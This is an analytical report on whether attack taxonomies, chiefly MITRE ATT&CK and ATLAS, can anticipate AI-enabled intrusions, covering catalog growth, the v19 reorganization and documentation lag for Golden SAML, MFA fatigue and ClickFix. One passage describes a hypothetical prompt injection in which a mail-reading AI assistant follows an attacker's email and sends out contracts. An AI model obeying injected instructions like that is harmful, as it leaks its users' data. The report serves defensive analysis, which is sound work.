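# Can attack taxonomies anticipate new AI-enabled intrusion techniques?

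## What is an attack taxonomy, and what would it mean for one to anticipate an attack?

An attack taxonomy, or catalog, is an organized list of ways to break into computer systems and misuse them. Security teams use these lists to label incidents, plan defenses and design tests. The best known is ATT&CK, which the American nonprofit research organization MITRE publishes for free and updates about twice a year. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organizations called ATT&CK critical or very important to their security operations. Academics also rely on it. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 417 papers that apply ATT&CK, some of them to threat modeling, which means working out who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them.

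ATT&CK is mainly a record of past attacks. MITRE began it in 2013 for exercises on its own network, in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to catch them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the measure of success MITRE used at the time: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" Attackers now have AI models that write code and run commands, and AI developers use ATT&CK and similar catalogs to judge how much their models could help an intruder. Whether a list of past methods is good enough for that depends on how often new methods fall outside it, which depends on how we define "new" and "outside".

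### Labeling a simple intrusion

In a hypothetical attack, a clerk in a company's accounts office receives an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. When the clerk opens the attachment, a program hidden in it reads login details from the computer's memory, including an administrator's password. The attacker uses that password to open the company's shared drive, copies a folder of customer contracts and sends the copy to an online storage account.

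ATT&CK has four levels for describing this. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, and a technique is the method that serves the aim. A sub-technique is a narrower variant of the method. A procedure is the concrete way in which a particular attacker carried it out. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrate all four levels with the theft of login details from memory, and the second row below follows that example. (LSASS is the part of Windows that checks logins.)

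| Step | Tactic | Technique | Sub-technique | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive email | Initial Access | Phishing | Spearphishing Attachment | The attacker sends one clerk a fake supplier's invoice |
| Stolen password | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping | LSASS Memory | The hidden program reads the login details of an administrator who used the clerk's computer that morning |
| Copied files | Collection | Data from Network Shared Drive | None | The attacker copies one folder of contracts |
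| Files sent out | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service | Exfiltration to Cloud Storage | The copy goes to a storage account that the attacker opened the day before |

A stricter analyst would add rows, because the clerk opening the file and the attacker using the administrator's account have their own entries. Tables for real attacks are longer. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri (2023) count eight tactics and 16 techniques for WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017.

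The levels change at different speeds. Attackers' aims hardly change, and Strom and colleagues call tactics "relatively static", though MITRE has redrawn some of them. Exfiltration once covered both copying files and sending them out. MITRE made copying a separate tactic, Collection, because the two acts can happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. Procedures change constantly, and Strom and colleagues accept that nobody can know all of them in advance. An attacker may replace the fake invoice with a fake parcel notice next week, which changes the procedure but not the technique.

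### What the catalogs classify

ATT&CK classifies attackers' behavior. ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalog, classifies attacks on AI systems, including some that only researchers have demonstrated. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies the flaws in software and hardware that make attacks possible, such as a program's failure to check what a user types into it. Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) sorts whole incidents into a handful of patterns, such as social engineering and denial of service, including a catch-all named "Everything Else". Because these catalogs classify different kinds of things, a count of "new" attacks will differ from one to another.

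The phrase "AI-enabled intrusion" also covers two situations. In the first, the attacker uses AI as a tool. A language model might write the fake invoice, or an AI agent might carry out the whole break-in on its own, including choosing the folder and sending it out. Every technique label in the table above would still apply. In the second, the attacker exploits an AI system inside the victim's network. Suppose the company runs an AI assistant that reads incoming mail and can open the shared drive. The attacker puts instructions in an email, a method called prompt injection, and the assistant follows them and sends out the contracts. Nobody steals a password, so a different technique has to replace the one in the table's second row. MITRE built ATLAS for attacks of this sort. One intrusion can combine both situations, but a catalog could cover AI as the attacker's tool well and AI as the target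 badly, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

### Levels of novelty

An attack can be new as a procedure, when someone carries out a known method in a way nobody had recorded. It can be new as a technique, when the method differs enough from earlier ones that defenders need another way to detect or stop it. Or it can rely on a new mechanism, exploiting a property of machines or people that no earlier attack had used.

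SQL injection has its own entry in CWE but not in ATT&CK. In this attack, someone types database commands into a form on a website, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. Strom and colleagues treat it as a detail of a wider technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, because, they argue, its variants do not differ much in how attackers perform them, how defenders detect them or how better software design prevents them.

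If SQL injection had first appeared when both catalogs already existed, it would have been a new weakness in CWE. In ATT&CK, it would have added only a line to an existing entry, because attackers had already broken in through flaws in public websites many times. A later attack that disguised the same commands in an unfamiliar way would have been new only as a procedure. People who disagree about whether an AI-enabled attack is "really new" may be looking at different levels.

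New mechanisms are probably the rarest of the three. *A Taxonomy of Computer Attacks with Applications to Wireless Networks*, a 2001 Virginia Tech dissertation, reported that most successful attacks exploited the same errors and weaknesses that had troubled computers for thirty years. This finding predates language models, so it gives us reason to expect old mechanisms behind most new attacks on ordinary systems, but much less reason to expect them behind attacks on AI assistants.

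### What a taxonomy should do, and what breadth costs

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) gives the classic list of requirements for a taxonomy, taken from a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso. Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no attack belongs in more than one, and exhaustive, so that together they include every possibility. Classification should be repeatable, so that different analysts give an attack the same label. Categories should also be unambiguous, accepted and useful. Howard and Longstaff expect any real taxonomy to fall short of some of these requirements.

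Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, took the system owner's point of view and sorted intrusions by technique and result, using data from an intrusion experiment. Gadelrab, Abou El Kalam and Deswarte (2007), in *Defining Categories to Select Representative Attack Test-Cases*, drew their own requirements from that work and two others. They say a scheme should be exhaustive, covering all possible attacks, known and unknown, and extensible, with room for new classes when new attacks appear. These two requirements seem inconsistent, since a scheme that already covered unknown attacks would not need extending. Gadelrab and colleagues also point out that the attackers in the 1997 experiment were students, so the resulting categories missed the methods of more experienced intruders. Any catalog built from observed attacks has some version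 of this problem.

Attack taxonomies most often fail the requirement that their categories be mutually exclusive. Gadelrab and colleagues find this fault in almost all of them and blame loosely defined categories, while Howard and Longstaff attribute it to real attackers combining several methods. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs* lists mutually exclusive categories among the good practices of incident-response teams, whereas Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy* warns that one incident may fall under several classes. MITRE does not try to make the categories in ATT&CK exclusive. When an attacker controls a machine through web traffic on an unusual port, the analyst applies one label for the web traffic and another for the port. Using both labels makes sense for defenders, who can look for either sign, but it complicates counting. If two analysts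 can label the same attack differently, they can also disagree about whether it fits the catalog at all.

Exhaustiveness is easier to achieve, but it can make a taxonomy less useful. Howard and Longstaff discuss a scheme that sorts attacks by result into corruption (someone alters information), leakage (information ends up where it should not be) and denial (a service becomes unavailable). Every attack fits one of these categories, with a few exceptions such as the theft of computing time. But the invented intrusion and a glance at a colleague's screen both count as "leakage", so a defender who knows only the category doesn't know what to look for. Howard and Longstaff conclude that placing all attacks in a few categories "provides limited information or insight". They also criticize the opposite approach, a complete list of methods, because it would be too long to use even if someone could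 write it.

As a rough measure, a label from a set of N equally likely categories carries log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three categories give about 1.6 bits. Al-Sada and colleagues count 191 techniques and 385 sub-techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK's section on company networks, and a choice among those 576 entries gives at most 9.2 bits. A label from the longer list can give the defender far more information, but the list also has many more places where a new method could fall between categories. Strom and colleagues deliberately place ATT&CK at a level of detail between broad models, such as Microsoft's STRIDE with its six categories of threat, and databases of individual software exploits.

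Howard and Longstaff tried to avoid the trade-off by describing each attack with five short lists, covering the tool, the vulnerability, the action, the target and the unauthorized result. They derived the lists mostly from theory and refined them on incidents reported between 1989 and 1997. The lists have 8, 3, 11, 7 and 5 items, which makes 9,240 combinations, many of them meaningless. The scheme can classify the invented intrusion. The hidden program is a "script or program", the login is an act to "authenticate" against an account, and the theft is an act to "copy" data, since the company still has the originals. Another tool on the list is the "autonomous agent", a program that operates independently of its user, with viruses and worms as examples. An AI agent that runs an intrusion unattended also fits that definition. The category is broad enough to include AI agents, so the fit doesn't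 show that Howard and Longstaff foresaw them in 1998.

### Grades of anticipation

Saying that a catalog "anticipated" an attack can therefore mean very different things. In the weakest sense, it means that an analyst can find a label for the attack after it has happened. Any exhaustive catalog meets this standard, and a broad one does so easily, so a match is informative only where the label is narrow enough to guide a defense.

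Prior listing, which is harder, means that the catalog had an entry for the method before its first known malicious use. Most ATT&CK entries came after that use, because MITRE takes them chiefly from reports of real attacks, though it also accepts some methods from published research. ATLAS leaves more room for early entries, and its editors grade each technique by whether the evidence comes from research, a realistic test or an actual attacker. Anyone can check prior listing by comparing two dates, but the date of first use is uncertain. Strom and colleagues observe that the vast majority of the incidents that organizations discover never become public, so attackers may have used a method for years before the first known case, and some entries that seem to predate a method's use will actually have followed it.

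The most demanding grade of anticipation is structural prediction, where the arrangement of the catalog points to a method before anyone has shown it, even in a laboratory. A grid like Howard and Longstaff's could in principle do this if a combination of tool and target had no known example and an analyst could say beforehand that it would work. The second condition matters most, because a grid with thousands of empty cells, most of which describe impossible attacks, does not predict the few that attackers later fill.

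Each of these grades also needs a stated level of novelty. The Phishing entry in ATT&CK predates any email written by a current language model, so MITRE listed AI-written phishing in advance as a technique. It did not list the specific procedure, and by its own account could not have. Neither fact is much evidence for or against foresight. A better test is whether an entry predates the first known attack and describes the method closely enough for a defender to have prepared for it.

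## How do new techniques enter the catalogs, and how much of the growth is new methods?

A method normally gets its own entry in ATT&CK after someone has caught an attacker using it and published a report of it. MITRE describes the catalog as "grounded in real-world observations". SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, says that MITRE does not add techniques on speculation, so a new entry means that attackers already use the method. This is a fair description of most entries, but it is slightly too strong because some come from published research.

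Under the rule, ATT&CK grows as people report and describe more methods, whether or not attackers have invented new ones. To find out whether they have, we need to look at what the new entries contain.

### From a report to an entry

MITRE accepts proposals from outside and credits the contributors in its release notes. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 19 (v19), released in April 2026, credits about 60 people and organizations, including staff of antivirus companies such as ESET and Sophos, banks such as DBS and U.S. Bank, and the American and South Korean government cybersecurity agencies. *Updates* (2026) for v20, released in October, credits only 12.

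The drop probably does not mean that outsiders lost interest. MITRE re-created many old entries in v19, and the new versions seem to credit the original contributors. Lucas Heiligenstein, for example, is on the v19 list. The new entry on disabling Windows event logs, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, cites a Heiligenstein report that MITRE's editors had retrieved in April 2022.

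Most contributors whose employers are listed work for organizations that defend networks or sell products to defend them. They can propose the methods they see, which favors methods that leave traces on a victim's machines. Fewer people are in a position to report a method that leaves traces elsewhere.

MITRE then has to decide whether a proposed method deserves its own entry. Strom and colleagues judge this by how the method is performed, detected and prevented, the same tests that kept SQL injection from having its own entry. A method that passes becomes a technique or a sub-technique. If it fails, MITRE can widen the description of an existing entry or list the case there as an example. It can also record a whole attack as a campaign, as it did in v20 with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A wider description or a new campaign doesn't change the number of techniques,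 so the totals don't reflect some changes in what attackers do.

New entries now come out each April and October, according to MITRE's *Version History*. Smaller releases in between contain corrections, "not typically new content". MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) list six corrected techniques and no new ones. A method reported in early May will therefore usually wait until October, even if MITRE accepts it at once.

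### Why the counts mislead

ATT&CK has separate sections for company networks (Enterprise), phones (Mobile) and industrial control systems (ICS), the computers that run factories and water plants. Enterprise is the largest, and the one people usually mean when they quote a number. The table's v11 figures come from the count by Al-Sada and colleagues, the v18 figures from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the last two rows from the 2026 release notes.

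| Version | Released | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v11 | April 2022 | 191 | 385 | 576 |
| v18 | October 2025 | 216 | 475 | 691 |
| v19 | April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| v20 | October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 |

The total rose by 130 entries, or about 23%, between v11 and v20. This increase doesn't measure how fast attackers come up with new methods, as v19 shows.

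There are at least three counts of the Enterprise entries MITRE added in v19. The difference between the v19 total and the previous one is six. The changelog from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists 23 additions, made up of nine techniques and 14 sub-techniques. The security-testing company Cymulate lists three. A net increase of six with 23 additions means that MITRE also removed 17 entries in the same release. The number of sub-techniques stayed at 475 because 14 were added and 14 were removed.

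The growth in the other two releases, v18 and v20, is simpler to explain. Tidal Cyber (2025), a company that builds its product on ATT&CK, counts 12 new techniques and sub-techniques in v18 and no removals, which implies that v17 had 679. In v20, MITRE added nine entries and the total rose by nine.

A higher technique count doesn't always mean new methods. The Mobile section grew from 77 techniques in v19 to 78 in v20 only because MITRE restored a retired entry, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in v11. In v18, MITRE had also restored Abuse Accessibility Features, which had been absent since v6.

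MITRE introduced sub-techniques to the ICS section in v19 and turned nine existing techniques into variants of five broader ones. Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, for example, both became kinds of Insecure Credentials. The number of techniques fell from 83 to 79, while the total number of entries, including sub-techniques, rose from 83 to 97. Only the place of those nine methods in the list had changed, but someone tracking techniques alone would conclude that attacks on industrial systems had become less varied, and someone tracking all entries would conclude the opposite.

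Growth also comes from decisions about what the catalog should cover. In April 2019, two years after WannaCry, MITRE added a tactic called Impact, for attacks that damage data or make systems unavailable, and put 14 new techniques in it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2019). That October, it extended the catalog to cloud services and added or updated 36 techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2019). MITRE can also reorganize coverage without expanding it. Version 16 replaced the platforms Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace with more general categories such as "Identity Provider" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2024), so analysts who had sorted labels by product needed to sort them again.

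### The split of Defense Evasion

Most of the 17 removals in v19 came from ATT&CK splitting its long-standing Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion covered everything attackers do to get past security measures, such as disguising a malicious program as an ordinary file or switching off antivirus software. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that Stealth is for behavior that security tools fail to notice while still running, and Defense Impairment is for behavior that disables or disrupts the tools. ATT&CK divides techniques between the two by the attacker's intent, and some appear under both.

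MITRE gave Stealth the old tactic's ID, TA0005, and gave Defense Impairment a new one, TA0112. It also retired the technique Impair Defenses (T1562), which had covered attacks on security tools. The main replacement is a new technique called Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), according to Hermes Codex, a security blog. Some of the old variants became separate techniques, such as restarting a computer in safe mode so that security software does not load. The single technique had become a tactic, Defense Impairment, which had 18 techniques by v20, according to *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a copy of the catalog that Rees keeps for students.

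A security team that found a switched-off antivirus program in 2025 would have recorded the tactic as TA0005 and the sub-technique as T1562.001. v19 retired T1562.001, which software can detect by checking old labels against the current list. TA0005 causes more trouble because it is still valid but now means Stealth, which is the wrong label for switching off antivirus software.

Hive Security (2026) warned two days before the release that rules using TA0005 would not break but would "describe a narrower world than they used to". A chart of TA0005 over several years would probably show a fall after April 2026 even if attackers' behavior had not changed. A researcher searching incident reports for new methods by looking for unfamiliar technique numbers could just as easily make the reverse error, finding T1685 and counting the disabling of antivirus software as an invention of 2026.

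Security teams have help with the conversion. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that most technique numbers did not change and that MITRE published a table showing where each affected entry went. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) offers a tool that finds the labels a new version affects. But where a technique now falls under both tactics, a 2025 label of "Defense Evasion" does not record whether the attacker wanted to hide or to disable something, so an analyst has to go back to the incident to find out.

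The restructuring also inflated the revision record. MITRE moved its entry on rootkits, programs that hide other malicious software, from version 1.3 to version 2.0, which counts as a major change. The description stayed the same, and the main change was to the name of the tactic it is listed under.

### Two entries about AI

Two of the techniques in v19, Query Public AI Services (T1682) and Generate Content (T1683), were unrelated to the split. They show how MITRE handles attackers' use of AI when it fits an existing aim.

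MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers attackers who ask language models and similar services for information about their targets. MITRE created the entry on March 25, 2026, about a month before the release, and credits Menachem Goldstein with proposing it. The entry gives two examples. Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used language models to identify think tanks, government organizations and experts it might deceive by email. APT42, an Iranian group, used them to look for official email addresses and research potential business partners.

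Attackers have always researched their targets, and ATT&CK already had an entry called Search Open Websites/Domains. The case for a separate entry for research done with an AI model depends on how we apply the tests of Strom and colleagues. The attacker works differently, because the model gathers and summarizes what a person would otherwise have read page by page, but detection and prevention hardly differ. MITRE concedes that much of the activity takes place where the target organization cannot see it and that preventive controls cannot easily stop it, but both are also true when an attacker reads the company's website.

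MITRE could therefore have widened the old entry. A better argument for a new one, which MITRE doesn't make, is that a different party can intervene, because the AI provider may see the questions and can close the account. That access also explains why the two reports behind the entry came from Microsoft and Google, which both provide AI services. If they and other providers had published nothing, the requirement of observed use would have kept the method out of ATT&CK, however common it was.

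The entry's date is weak evidence of when the practice began. Microsoft published its report in February 2024, and MITRE's editors had retrieved it by March, two years before they created the entry.

Generate Content covers making text, sound, images and video for use in deception, with one sub-technique for written material and another for audio and video. AI evidently prompted its addition, and most of the reports it cites are about AI, but its definition is much wider. According to the changelog, attackers may write the material by hand, pay someone else to produce it, or use AI tools, so the technique also includes forgery methods that predate those tools.

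In the hypothetical intrusion at the accounts office, the fake supplier's invoice needed only one label before v19, Spearphishing Attachment. T1683 is so broad that the invoice now needs it as a second label, for the writing, even if the attacker typed every word. Comparing labels per attack before and after April 2026 would therefore make intrusions seem to have grown more elaborate. Counting uses of T1683 will not show how often attackers use AI, because the label is the same whether or not AI wrote the text.

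MITRE lists other uses of AI separately from these two. Writing malicious code with AI falls under Develop Capabilities, and getting access to an AI tool has its own older entry, named Artificial Intelligence. An attacker who signs up for a chatbot, asks it about a company and has it write an email to the clerk would receive three labels, even though the work might take only ten minutes.

### Sorting the additions

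MITRE does not mark which additions are new methods, so the classification below is this report's own. Other analysts would classify some of the entries differently. It covers additions to the Enterprise section in the three most recent releases.

| Class | Test | v18 | v19 | v20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behavior | Attackers are not known to have used the method five years before the release | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
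| Old behavior newly recorded | Attackers had used it for longer, but it had no entry of its own | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Old behavior on a new platform | A familiar act, carried out on another kind of system | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reorganization | MITRE moved, split, renamed or regrouped existing material | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Not sorted | | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| All additions | | 12 | 23 | 9 | 44 |

The sorting is complete only for v19. It omits six of the 12 additions in v18. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* names one of the other six as new. The table includes the remaining five based on their ID numbers and subjects, so one or two could belong to an earlier release. In v20, five entries cannot be classified by name alone: Anti-Automation Evasion, its two sub-techniques, and one new sub-technique each under Stage Capabilities and Disable or Modify Tools.

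Reorganization is the largest class, and all of it comes from v19. Most of these entries are the old contents of Impair Defenses, along with two log-deletion entries that MITRE moved from elsewhere. Impersonation and Email Spoofing also belong to this class because they were existing techniques that became variants of a new one, Social Engineering.

The nine old behaviors that MITRE has only recently recorded are a mixed group. Four come from v18:

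- Delay Execution, in which malicious software waits before it runs.
- Selective Exclusion, in which ransomware spares some files, for instance so that the machine keeps working.
- Backup Software Discovery, in which an attacker looks for a victim's backup programs.
- Search Threat Vendor Data, in which attackers read what security companies have published about attacks, including their own.

None of these needed a technical advance in 2025. Generate Content, its two sub-techniques, and a v19 sub-technique for switching off the Windows firewall belong to the same class. The last is from v20 and covers stealing app-specific passwords, which a program can use to log in to an account without the usual second login check.

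Three entries apply a familiar action to another kind of system. Container CLI/API, the one Tenable names, covers running commands in containers, the sealed packages in which many companies now run their software. Poisoned Pipeline Execution covers getting a company's automated build system to run the attacker's code. The third, from v20, covers sending data out through an AI agent. Rees names only three of the five new techniques in v20. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, mentions AI-agent data theft and app-specific passwords among the additions, and these are very probably the other two.

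That leaves four entries as new behavior. MITRE added two in v20, for direct and indirect prompt injection. The other two, from v19, are Query Public AI Services and a sub-technique for hiding malicious code in invisible Unicode characters.

Both v19 entries are open to dispute. Anyone who thinks asking a chatbot about a company is just another way of searching the web would move Query Public AI Services out of the class. The entry on invisible characters cites only reports from 2025, but ATT&CK already had an entry for Right-to-Left Override, a related trick in which a hidden character reverses the order of letters in a file name.

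More of the entries could arguably count as new behavior. The sub-technique for audio and video covers both photo editing and altering a person's voice or face during a live call, which is much newer. The entries on build systems, AI agents and app-specific passwords could also count as new if we put more weight on the system or the type of password than on the act.

Cymulate's list of new entries in v19 conflicts completely with this sorting. It contains Social Engineering, Exploitation for Defense Impairment and the sub-technique for the Windows firewall. The first two are reorganizations here. Deceiving people is hardly a new behavior, and Exploitation for Defense Impairment takes over part of an older technique, which MITRE kept for the remainder and renamed Exploitation for Stealth. Cymulate may have been looking for entries with no direct predecessor, but then it should also have listed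 the two AI techniques, which D3 Security lists as new.

Most of the recent growth in ATT&CK comes from something other than new methods, even if we resolve the disputes over sorting very generously. Four of the 33 sorted entries, or 12%, are new behavior. If we count only the two prompt-injection entries, the share falls to 6%. If we count every doubtful entry and all 11 unsorted entries as new behavior, it rises to 19 of 44, or 43%. A fairer comparison might leave out the entries that come from the reorganization, which is bookkeeping. Four of the remaining 16 sorted entries, or 25%, are new behavior.

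Three of the four entries in that small class are about AI, and the fourth mentions hidden prompt injections as one use of invisible characters. This may be partly because MITRE's editors were looking for AI methods, since the v20 release notes present AI-related techniques as part of the release's biggest change.

The evidence for new methods is also stronger for attacks on AI systems than for attacks that use AI as a tool. The prompt-injection entries describe something attackers could not do to a company before it had AI systems. The entries for attackers' own use of AI mostly describe old aims, such as researching a target or writing a convincing lie, and at most one describes new behavior.

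## What happened when earlier attacks did not fit the categories?

When attackers use a method that ATT&CK does not list, analysts can file it under a broader entry until MITRE writes a new one. Three methods that did not depend on AI show how long this can take: forging login tokens, as attackers did in the SolarWinds intrusions; wearing users down with repeated login prompts; and persuading people to paste harmful commands into their own computers, a trick called ClickFix. Methods without an entry were not always unknown, since researchers had described token forging three years before anyone reported an attacker doing it.

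### Forged login tokens

Many companies let employees log in once to use email, file storage and other services. An identity server checks the employee's password and issues a signed token, which the other services accept because they trust the signature. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is a common standard for these tokens. An attacker who steals the signing key can create valid tokens in any employee's name.

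Reiner (2017) described this attack in *Golden SAML* on November 21 for the security company CyberArk, which released a tool for it the same day. The attack works only for someone who has already broken into the network and reached the key, and it doesn't exploit a flaw in SAML. Once an attacker has the key, the attack is hard to stop. Changing an employee's password makes no difference because the forged token doesn't depend on it. Reiner modeled the attack on the "golden ticket", an older method of forging the equivalent credentials inside a Windows network.

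The first documented use of it was in the SolarWinds intrusions, according to Reiner's *Golden SAML Revisited* (2020). The attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, which reached about 18,000 customers, and then broke further into a much smaller number of them. MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) attributes the campaign to APT29, a group within Russia's foreign intelligence service, and dates its start to August 2019 and its discovery to mid-December 2020. It gives no date for the first forged token, so the first malicious use could fall anywhere in those 16 months.

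MITRE reacted within days. MITRE ATT&CK's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) gives December 17, 2020 as the creation date of the entry for forged SAML tokens. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists a MITRE post of December 22 on new techniques from the intrusion. Securonix's *Detecting SolarWinds / SUNBURST / ECLIPSER Supply Chain Attacks* already uses the new entry's number, T1606.002, while describing it as "not yet published as part of ATT&CK". Reiner's 2017 post had given analysts the name "golden SAML" for the method, and now they also had an ATT&CK number, probably from MITRE's post, before the entry was published. The entry came out in version 8.2, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Website Changelog* dates to January 27, 2021. MITRE usually holds new techniques for a regular release. The next one was on April 29, so waiting for it would have delayed the entry by 92 days.

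The changes in 8.2 also show that it can be hard to count what one attack adds. MITRE ATT&CK gained five entries. Three cover forged web credentials in general, forged SAML tokens and forged web cookies. The fourth covers a related method, in which the attacker changes a company's settings so that its services trust the attacker's own signing key. The fifth, Group Policy Modification, covers an existing method whose entry MITRE moved down a level after widening its parent entry.

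Before then, ATT&CK already covered parts of the attack. It had entries for stealing private keys, which comes before the forgery, and for logging in with something other than a password, which comes after it. An analyst could have used both labels and left no sign that a step was missing. Defenders most needed to know about the forgery, because they could then look for a login at a service for which the identity server never issued a token.

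Only three of the roughly 70 techniques and sub-techniques now listed on the campaign's page come from the new entries in 8.2. Most of the attackers' actions were ordinary by ATT&CK's standards, such as listing user accounts, running scripts and deleting their own tools.

Analysts also disagreed about which labels to apply. Recorded Future (2020), a threat-intelligence company, compared early reports on the intrusion and found that the security company FireEye listed seven techniques and 10 sub-techniques, while Microsoft listed four techniques and six sub-techniques. The two companies may have seen different parts of the attack. But if a researcher had only one of these reports, their view of how well the attack fitted the catalog would have depended on which one it was.

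### Repeated login prompts

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity beyond the password, often a prompt that the user approves with one tap on their phone. In what security teams call "MFA fatigue", an attacker who already has the password keeps trying to log in, and each attempt sends a new prompt, until the user approves one by mistake or to make the prompts stop.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation* (2022) lists APT29 among the groups that have used this technique. One of its sources is *Suspected Russian Activity Targeting Government and Business Entities Around the Globe* (Jenkins, Hawley and colleagues, 2021), a report that the security company Mandiant published on December 6, 2021. The first public description and the first known use therefore date from then or earlier. MITRE created the entry on April 1, 2022 and published it in version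 11 on April 25. It is unclear whether analysts had an agreed provisional label in the meantime.

They could have used Valid Accounts, an existing label for attackers who log in with real credentials. That would have been accurate but not very helpful, because the usual advice about stolen passwords is to turn on MFA, and these victims already had it. The advice in the new entry is to replace one-tap approval with a code the user types in, limit how many prompts the system can send, and look for bursts of prompts. That is enough for a separate entry under the tests of Strom and colleagues.

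MITRE has since widened the entry's description to cover a second way of starting the attack, without adding a new entry. Where a company lets employees reset forgotten passwords themselves, an attacker can use that feature to send prompts without knowing the password. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1621 Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation* reproduces the description, which cites a 2023 source for this variant.

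### Commands that victims paste themselves

In a ClickFix attack, a web page or email attachment shows a fake error message or a fake test to prove that the visitor is human. It tells the visitor to fix the error or pass the test by opening a command window and pasting in some text. The text is a harmful command that the page has copied to the visitor's clipboard.

Proofpoint's *From Clipboard to Compromise* dates the earliest case the company saw to March 1, 2024, when a criminal group it calls TA571 sent more than 100,000 messages to thousands of organizations. A second set of attackers used the method from early April. The name "ClickFix" first referred to a third set of attacks, which researchers found in mid-April, and later came to mean the method in general. *Attack Techniques* (2024), a post on a Microsoft security employee's blog, text/plain, described the method on June 4 and linked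 to another company's walkthrough.

MITRE did not create an entry covering ClickFix until March 18, 2025, and published it in version 17 of ATT&CK on April 22. MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2025) lists it as Malicious Copy and Paste, a sub-technique of User Execution, which covers attacks that need the victim to run something. Before then, analysts could accurately label ClickFix as User Execution, but that label also applies to someone opening an infected attachment, where security software has a file to scan. With ClickFix there may be no file until the victim has run the command, and Proofpoint notes that antivirus programs have trouble inspecting the clipboard.

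The new sub-technique has not fully replaced the old label. MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* still lists Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data, under the parent technique, although the entry describes a typical ClickFix attack with a fake human-verification test. Vidar, a similar program that also spreads through fake tests, is listed under the sub-technique. Anyone who counts ClickFix attacks by the new label will miss Lumma Stealer.

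### How long the entries took

Documentation lag is the time between a method's first known malicious use and the publication of its own entry. A provisional label here means any name or number analysts could use for the method before that entry was published.

| | Golden SAML | Repeated login prompts | ClickFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public description | November 21, 2017 | By December 6, 2021 | By June 4, 2024 |
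| First known malicious use | Between August 2019 and mid-December 2020 | By December 6, 2021 | March 1, 2024 |
| First provisional label | November 21, 2017 ("golden SAML") | Not established | Mid-2024 ("ClickFix") |
| Own ATT&CK entry | January 27, 2021 | April 25, 2022 | April 22, 2025 |
| Documentation lag | About 6 weeks to 18 months | At least 140 days | 417 days |

The range for Golden SAML is wide because nobody has published the date of the first forgery. The lower end is probably the better measure of MITRE's speed, because the Microsoft notice that MITRE cites for the forged tokens was dated December 13, 2020, 45 days before the ATT&CK entry. The upper end is a better measure of how long attackers may have been using the method before ATT&CK listed it.

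The three delays differed mainly in the time before MITRE created an entry. MITRE created the Golden SAML entry four days after Microsoft's notice, the login-prompt entry 116 days after Mandiant's report, and the ClickFix entry 382 days after Proofpoint's first sighting. It then took 41 days to publish the Golden SAML entry (most of the 45-day total), 24 days for the login-prompt entry, and 35 days for the ClickFix entry.

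The release calendar doesn't explain why ClickFix took so long. Version 16, released on October 31, 2024, left it out even though it had been publicly described 149 days earlier. Version 11 included login prompts 140 days after Mandiant's report. MITRE may have wanted to see whether ClickFix would last, or may have had other priorities. It added an entry for SolarWinds outside the normal schedule, after one of the most serious espionage cases in years, with government agencies among the victims. With only three cases this is a guess, but the speed of an entry seems to depend more on how much attention an attack receives than on how new the method is.

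MITRE created its entry for researching targets with language models two years after Microsoft reported that attackers were doing this, so the delay can exceed 417 days.

### Unknown, or only missing from the catalog?

Reiner's description of Golden SAML and the tool for it were publicly available from November 2017. MITRE published eight numbered releases of ATT&CK between then and the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusions, but none included the technique, probably because MITRE prefers to list attacks that have been observed. That preference is useful, because a catalog full of laboratory attacks would be harder to use. But it meant that defenders who relied on ATT&CK alone would not have learned about Golden SAML, while those who read security blogs could have.

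Reiner presents Golden SAML as one of the "rare cases" in which defenders anticipate an attack before criminals or spies use it. CyberArk sells products that protect signing keys, so it has an interest in this account, but the dates support it. The head start did not help much in practice. Reiner says many organizations did not know about the threat and did not monitor SAML logins, especially before SolarWinds. We also cannot rule out that the attackers learned the method from CyberArk's post.

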